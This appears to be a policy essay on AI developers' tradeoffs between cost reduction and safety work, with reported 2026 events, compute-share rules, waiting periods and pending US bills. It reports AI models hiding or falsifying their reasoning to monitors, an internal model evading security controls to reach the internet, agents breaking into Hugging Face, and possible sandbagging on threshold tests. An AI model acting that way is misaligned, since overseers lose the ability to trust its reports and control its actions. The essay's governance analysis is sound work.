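Customers can also save money when the list price stays the same. Suppose an agent's work on a large program costs $10, including $6 for rereading files. September's 75% cut in the charge for processed text would save $4.50, lowering the bill by 45%, even though the list price was still $10 and $50.

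The list price also doesn't track the price of a fixed level of ability. In tests that Anthropic published, Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance jobs, up from 17.9% for Fable 5.1. Opus 5.5, from the line of models below Fable, scored 45.5% on a difficult coding test where Fable 5.1 had scored 32.4%. If Opus 5.5 costs less than Fable, as Opus 4.8 did, then the price of coding ability at Fable 5.1's level has fallen more than Fable's list price. The broader measurements that put *r* between 5 and 13 are a much more reliable basis for a forecast.

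### The models held back in autumn 2026

By November 2026, high cost was no longer the main reason people gave for keeping models private. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and that researchers had found hard or impossible to contain in internal tests. The most advanced sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false account of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

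The sources were anonymous, and worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter than others do. But neither company denied the main point. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might hold back even if that hurt the company.

Six days later, Amodei published the essay that announced Anthropic's delay. The passages quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) show that the company had taken several separate steps. News reports, including Johnson's, often treated the delay as one six-week pause.

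| Step | What it holds up | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in general releases | New frontier models for the public | When the misuse classifiers are good enough |
| Limit on internal use | Full staff use of one frontier model | No date given |
| Delay to pre-training | The next generation of models | January 2027 at the earliest |
| Waiting period | Use of a new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days after training |

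The pause in general releases is the closest to the choice in the window, because Anthropic delayed some models it could have launched after finding that its classifiers weren't yet good enough for more capable models. As with Fable, the company needs this safety work before it can sell. The limit on internal use is different because Anthropic had no customer to satisfy, yet it gave up some of its own researchers' use of the model while it improved monitoring and controls.

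The pre-training delay has stricter aims but may achieve less than its length suggests. Amodei wanted the time to improve the model's conduct and to protect its parameters from theft. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he calls six weeks very substantial when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead.

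Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the delay would push back the arrival of dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research would continue while pre-training is on hold, so the eventual training run could use better methods. Lifland expects the 14-day waiting period to have a larger effect. If Anthropic applied it to every new model, AI that can do all AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and AI that can do nearly all office work about four weeks later. These figures come from a model of future progress with very wide uncertainty, and they measure only the delay in capability. Six weeks of better security could be valuable even if it didn't delay capability at all.

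Anthropic's staffing changes bear most directly on the choice between making a system cheaper and making it safer. Nolan reports that in recent months the company had moved dozens of technical staff, with no end date, to alignment (making models behave as people intend), security, monitoring and safeguards. Most came from pre-training, inference and reinforcement learning (training models by rewarding success). The company was also moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

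Inference engineers make models cheaper to run, so at least one developer, Anthropic, has moved some of the people who do that work to safety while it had strong rivals and had just sold shares to the public. Anthropic didn't say how many came from inference or how many stayed, and it may have hired replacements. Even so, this is better evidence than a promise, because the company immediately gives up the work those engineers were doing on inference.

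*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security controls and gained access to the internet. Amodei described Anthropic's delay as a precaution, not a response to an incident. A forecast should treat these delays differently, because many companies will pause after an accident that frightens them, but fewer will do so as a precaution.

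A pause can let a rival release first. OpenAI had also paused some work after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic released Fable 5.1 before OpenAI's expected new model, Astra. It is unclear whether the pause delayed Astra.

### What the companies did with their private models

A model may be in heavy use even if it isn't available to the public. According to Mills, an Anthropic mathematician used a research version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped prove hundreds of other results. Unreleased models were also responsible for some of the worst safety incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face.

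The companies also used private models to develop new ones. Anthropic must normally apply new models to capability research soon after training them, or it would not need its 14-day waiting period. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and it fell to 1.4 when models from other companies were included. METR saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

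Mythos Preview had already made this hard to judge. Anthropic concluded in April that the model's unusually large gains had not come from AI speeding up its research, and that the model hadn't reached the company's limit for automated research, but it was less confident of this than for any earlier model. By summer, the doubts had grown. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but said they might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold already.

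One of METR's charts allows a rough estimate of how far ahead the private models were. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* compares the best model available to most Anthropic employees with the best public one for each day from late February to late September. The average gap was about 5 points on Anthropic's version of an index of overall ability, or 5.4 counting the period when Fable was withdrawn. Five points would be four months of progress if the index rose by 15 points a year, and two months if it rose by 30. The gap also varied widely around the average, since it shrinks whenever the company releases a model.

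A developer doesn't necessarily spend a delay before release on safety. During the fifteen weeks before Fable's launch, Anthropic's staff could use a Mythos model for safety research, cost reduction or building its successor, and the company hasn't published how much they used it for each. Anthropic estimates that safety's share of its research compute was 6%, but that estimate covers a week after the launch.

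### How much three cases can support

None of these cases is a true window. o3 was expensive only at a setting that few customers needed. Mythos Preview cost a lot to serve but was probably already cheaper than people for some work. Nobody outside the companies knows what the models of autumn 2026 cost to run, so they may already be cheap enough to sell.

Three cases are also a very small sample. If a share *p* of developers behaved a certain way, the chance that three independent cases would all show that behaviour would be *p*³, which is still 5% when *p* is 37%. So even perfect agreement would be compatible with most developers behaving differently. And the cases aren't independent, because Anthropic, which presents itself as unusually careful, is responsible for one and for most of what is known about another. Google, xAI and the Chinese developers don't appear at all. A company that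 quietly made a costly model cheap and did little testing would be much less likely to attract attention.

Anthropic's situation differed from a true window in ways that push the prediction in both directions. Anthropic waited nine weeks to release Fable widely, whereas a system that starts at 20 times the human wage might have few ordinary buyers for 14 to 22 months, which would give a safety team far more time before launch became profitable. But cost reduction would then decide whether the company had a mass market at all, so its managers would have a stronger reason to keep their best engineers on it. Anthropic could move inference staff in November 2026 while customers kept paying for models that were already cheap enough to sell.

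The cases are more useful for predicting what kind of safety work a developer would do than how much. A developer will probably build misuse safeguards in most windows, because it can't easily sell a dangerous model without them. Developers also studied the system's conduct in the first two cases, but testers of o3 had little time and Anthropic's first review of Mythos Preview lasted a day. It seems reasonable to expect some of that research in a future window, but not to assume it will fill the time available. The autumn transfers are the best evidence that a developer might go further, but they came after months of serious incidents and public criticism. A developer whose expensive system had caused no trouble might never face that pressure.

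## Choosing rules that would move effort towards safety

In these cases, the developers had to do much of the safety work before they could sell their models. A rule for every developer could get more safety work from them, because a company that obeys it doesn't fall behind rivals that must obey it too. In Gan's race model, a common rule reduced the danger far more than one company's restraint did. The developers could agree on such a rule themselves, or a government could impose it.

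### What competition law lets developers agree

An agreement between developers could take effect sooner than a law, but competition law limits what rivals can promise each other. The US Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output as illegal, whatever their benefits. If two developers agreed to keep their human-level systems off the market for six months, or to stop cutting prices, a court might treat the agreement the same way.

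A safety motive might not make an agreement between competitors legal. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe work, but the Court rejected any defence that relied on competition itself being harmful. European law is more open to agreements that benefit consumers, though it also protects competition in research. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required.

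A developer can still decide alone to slow down. Developers can usually share safety research and design common tests, as long as they don't coordinate prices or launch dates. They can also lobby together for a law. The US government can sponsor voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act, which gives the companies a defence against competition-law claims. A law that puts the same duty on each company separately avoids such claims, because the companies don't have to agree on anything.

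### Minimum shares of compute

The AI Futures Project suggests that the US government make leading developers use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, which would leave at most 5% for capability research. Serving paying customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, and safety research probably took around 4%. The first share would therefore have to more than double, and the second would probably have to rise about sixfold.

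Auditors with employee-level access would check what the chips were doing. A developer might try to pass off its own research as work for customers, for example by having another company generate training data with its model and then buying the data. It could also train new models on records of customers' work. The proposal would ban both.

Customers would get more capacity straight away but wait longer for better models. The developer could fill most of the 70% with older, cheaper models while its human-level system had few buyers. If demand fell short, the developer would have to lower prices or give more away.

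The spirit of the safety minimum is harder to enforce. A company could use a quarter of its chips for large experiments that teach little, and an auditor who measured only compute would pass the company.

Dean and Larsen have since proposed capping the share of compute that companies use for capability research, with each company free to choose how to use the rest. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay very rapid, AI-driven progress by a year. In their example of a somewhat looser limit, capability research falls from 64% of compute to 19%. Of the 45 percentage points freed, 32 go to serving customers, and about 7 each go to safeguard classifiers and to research with little effect on capability. A cap without a safety minimum could therefore mainly increase sales.

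### A duty that starts at a danger threshold

*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes making the duty conditional. The government would first specify which kinds of automated AI research were likely to pose severe risks, and at what level. It would then give developers that passed that threshold incentives to move chips and staff out of the risky work. Those resources could go towards using existing AI more widely, or towards research that makes the models safer or society better able to withstand them.

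This should do customers little harm, since nothing changes below the threshold and they may get more capacity above it. People who disagree about the danger can also both accept it, because a sceptic who thinks no developer will ever reach the threshold loses nothing by agreeing.

But a developer could comply without doing any extra safety work. It could move its capability researchers to cost reduction and satisfy the rule entirely by selling the system more widely. It might also try to appear to stay below the threshold by training its models to do badly on the relevant tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could catch this by training a model further on the task and seeing whether a hidden ability appears.

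Checking would depend on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the US Commerce Department. Fist and colleagues want Congress to give it at least $84 million a year and let it place staff inside the companies. They hope developers will publish how they divide their compute, but don't want the law to require it. They also suggest CAISI could help pay for the compute that developers' alignment teams use. This subsidy would affect a developer's choice between cheaper and safer AI during the window more directly than the threshold does, because it would make safety research cheaper for the company.

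### Waiting periods and the 90-day amendment

Amodei proposes five principles for federal law, including a speed limit on AI that builds better AI. In wording that Lifland quotes, developers couldn't use a new model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve later ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Customers could use the model in the meantime, so they would lose little at first.

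Auditors would have to decide whether the model's work inside the company counted as capability research. The developer could also split one big advance into several small ones and argue that none was significant. Even an honest developer would keep its researchers working with the previous model. For that reason, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that the rule would delay superintelligence by about four months. Lifland expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay AI that can do nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. Both estimates are shorter than the extra year or two Amodei had hoped to gain. They both come from the AI Futures Project's model of progress, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent estimates would be.

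Anthropic's own 14-day version is much shorter. If six more generations of Claude follow once AI starts improving itself, as Häggström (2026) supposes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the waits would add up to 84 days. The AI Futures Project has suggested allowing only models at least nine months old to help with AI research.

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) expect a compute cap to slow research immediately and a waiting period to bring more of its benefit later. Setting politics aside, they would use both.

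A waiting period keeps the new system out of capability research for a few months, but it doesn't require safety work. The developer could use those months for testing or for making the system cheaper. A distilled copy of equal ability probably wouldn't count as an improvement, so the new system could help train it during the wait.

Under Patel's amendment, no model could help build its successor until it had been publicly available for at least 90 days. The company could take the time it needed to build safeguards before release, and the public version could refuse to do advanced AI research. In Patel's example, Anthropic could use Mythos for its own AI research only if Fable had also been on sale. He wants outsiders to find faults in a model, and governments to see what it can do, before it helps build the next one.

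A developer could easily evade this rule if its system is expensive to run. It could offer the system to everyone at $2,400 an hour, attract almost no users and wait out the 90 days. A law could prevent that by requiring subsidised access for outside researchers or a minimum amount of use.

The amendment also means that testing slows down a company in a hurry. Under Amodei's version, the weeks a developer spends on tests after training count towards the wait, whereas under Patel's each extra week of testing before release postpones the model's use in research by a week. The developer might respond by blocking more requests than necessary, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, or by testing less.

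### When making AI cheaper is the safer choice

Most of these proposals respond to the danger that a developer would spend the window building a more capable model, whereas the original worry was that it would spend the window cutting costs instead of improving safety. Serving customers looks fairly safe by comparison, so minimum shares, caps and conditional reallocation all push developers towards it. But a company that must use most of its chips for customers has a strong reason to make its models cheaper to run.

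That is an improvement if the company has tested the model it is selling, its misuse safeguards work, and the chips would otherwise have gone into a more dangerous successor. Wide use may then help, since customers find faults that a safety team missed and their payments make the company less desperate for its next release.

When each hour of use carries some chance of serious harm, lowering the price is itself dangerous because customers will use the system more. Suppose customers spend $240 million a month on a system that costs $2,400 an hour, and someone causes a serious incident once in every million hours. Customers buy 100,000 hours a month, so there is an incident about once every ten months. At $120 an hour, the same money buys 2 million hours, and there are two incidents a month. Safeguards would have to prevent 95% of these to return to the earlier rate, and more if total spending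 also rose, as it probably would.

A high price also keeps out some criminals, but not a government with a large budget. Because one successful biological attack could kill a great many people, a developer should be much more reluctant to rely on safeguards that work only most of the time to block help with biological weapons. Anthropic restricts Mythos 5 to vetted organisations, which is a better model for such abilities than a rule that rewards a developer for each additional customer.

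Cost reduction can also weaken a limit on capability research. These rules measure how long chips are in use, not how much work they do in that time. If running the system becomes ten times cheaper, 5% of a company's chips can run as many AI researchers as 50% could before. The limit would still restrict large training runs, but it would restrict the AI's own research less and less. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that people could still make inference more efficient even during a complete pause on capability work. A regulator would therefore need to lower the cap as costs fell, or also limit the capability of the models doing the research.

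### Telling safety research from capability research

The same experiment can serve both safety and commercial goals. For example, training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it less likely to do something harmful and also makes it a better product. The company knows far better than a regulator which goal it had in mind.

The AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish the code and results from their safety compute. A developer that used this compute for capability research would then bear the full cost while its rivals benefited. However, researchers may avoid experimenting on the company's newest models and methods, because publication would reveal them, and this would make the safety work less relevant to the systems that need it. So the project would start with a minimum share of about 5%, let auditors approve some exceptions, and raise the share to 25% only once the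 arrangement was producing safety results without much capability progress. Companies could also donate the compute to outside safety groups.

Dean and Larsen's stricter definition counts mixed work as capability research, so some of the most useful safety work would have to compete with ordinary capability research for room under the cap. Distillation might also count towards the cap, because a cheaper model lets the company run more AI researchers. If so, the cap would slow cost savings that need large training runs, but not those from caching and better inference software.

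Any of these rules also needs a reliable record of what the chips did. In Dean and Larsen's scheme, the company logs every job, including who started it, which chips and data it used, and how long it ran. AI systems and people then classify the jobs. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 projects chosen at random from those it says don't improve capability. An outside auditor checks the result.

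They don't think this basic version could withstand a company determined to cheat, which might rent chips elsewhere or mislabel its research. They argue that additional measures could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, the error would be tolerable under a 15% cap, but a company allowed only 5% for capability research could be using 11%, more than twice its limit, without the auditor being able to tell.

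Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that waiting periods need these records too, because a company could otherwise run the forbidden model on chips that nobody was monitoring.

### The bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals for regulating leading AI developers that Congress had as of 4 December 2026. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models tested and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

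Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both would rely on independent organisations for testing. A developer would have a strong reason to do whatever safety work the testers asked for, but once its model had passed, it could assign the rest of its staff to cutting costs. The main drawback for customers would be a delay if the testers were slow.

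The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties, comes closest to governing how a developer divides its effort. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use and before release. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. CAISI could also require developers to set and follow limits on how fast capability grows, or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". That power might support a cap on research compute, but a cap alone wouldn't guarantee that the freed chips went to safety.

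Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to come into effect. If it became law on the day a developer got its human-level system, a 16-month window would close before those measures applied. The Commerce Secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately, but that power is better suited to an obvious danger than to a company that is neglecting safety research.

Developers are also trying to shape the law. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged a leaked draft that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers in October to be much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act. Amodei asks for more in his November principles, including government power to block a company's internal use of a dangerous model. According to passages quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he also wants states to remain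 free to go further in most areas and companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness. A reader could judge Anthropic's position by comparing Amodei's essay with whatever bill text the company supports next.

### Would domestic rules help foreign rivals?

An American law would bind only American developers, leaving Chinese ones free to catch up. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at about four to eight months but thinks China would need roughly a year to catch up if American progress stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and methods. It also warns that American companies are far from secure against state hackers. Supporters of slowing down therefore argue that racing ahead could mean building a system for China to steal, and that a slower pace with much better security might end in a larger lead.

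Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, relies instead on the US lead in hardware. The US has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and compute should matter more as AI systems do more of the research. By a rough calculation, if China put half of its compute into capability research and American developers were capped at 15% of theirs, the Americans would still have 2.7 times as much research compute in total. With a 5% cap, they would have slightly less than China.

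That comparison treats each country as one developer. Parrack considers the possibility that China would pool its compute when the US couldn't. Competition law is one reason American companies might struggle to pool theirs. The advantage also depends on export controls on chips, which Amodei wants Congress to tighten.

Rules that favour customers bring another problem, because the more widely a developer sells its best system, the more answers a foreign company can collect to train its own, a practice called distillation. Selling older models instead would give that company less to learn from, and classifiers that detect attempts at distillation could help.

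These replies support a slowdown of months rather than years. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, so it would probably require an agreement with China. A rule that protects a few months of safety work during the window is much less demanding, so the objection about foreign competitors is weaker against it.

### Two rules applied to one developer

The developer from the earlier examples has a system that initially costs 20 times the human wage. That cost falls tenfold a year, and the developer's window lasts 16 months. A rival gets an equally expensive system four months later. Suppose the AI Futures Project's minimum shares leave so little compute for distillation that costs fall only fivefold a year. For Patel's amendment, suppose each company needs two months to build its safeguards before release.

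| | No new rule | Minimum shares | 90-day amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader breaks even | Month 16 | Month 22 | Month 16 |
| Rival breaks even, if the rule binds it | Month 20 | Month 26 | Month 20 |
| Safety's share of compute | About 4% | At least 25% | No minimum |
| Leader's system can start capability research | Month 0 | Month 0, within the 5% | Month 5 |

Under the minimum shares, the leader keeps the four-month lead that it would lose by slowing down alone. A foreign rival not covered by the law could still overtake it unless the leader's costs fell a little over sixfold a year.

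The leader could well manage that, because engineers who no longer had chips for capability research might move to inference software. If they brought the rate back to tenfold, the window would last 16 months again, and if they raised it to fifteenfold, it would last only 13. Safety research would still get much more computing. Over 16 months, a 25% share equals about four months of the whole company's computing, compared with about three weeks at 4%.

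The 90-day amendment does less for safety directly. The leader releases its system in month 2, when an hour costs about $1,600, and can use it for capability research from month 5, when an hour costs about $900. Few people will have used the system by then unless the law requires cheaper access. For five months the system is available for safety research, but the leader can use it for cost reduction instead, and probably would for much of that time with a rival four months behind.

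A safety minimum alongside the amendment would reserve some of those months for safety. The AI Futures Project recommends trying a minimum of 5% to 20% now, before anybody needs the full version. At 10%, the developer would do about two and a half times as much safety computing as it does today and still have most of its chips for customers and research. It would lose far less time to foreign rivals than under the full minimum shares, and auditors could learn whether the published work was good before the share rose.
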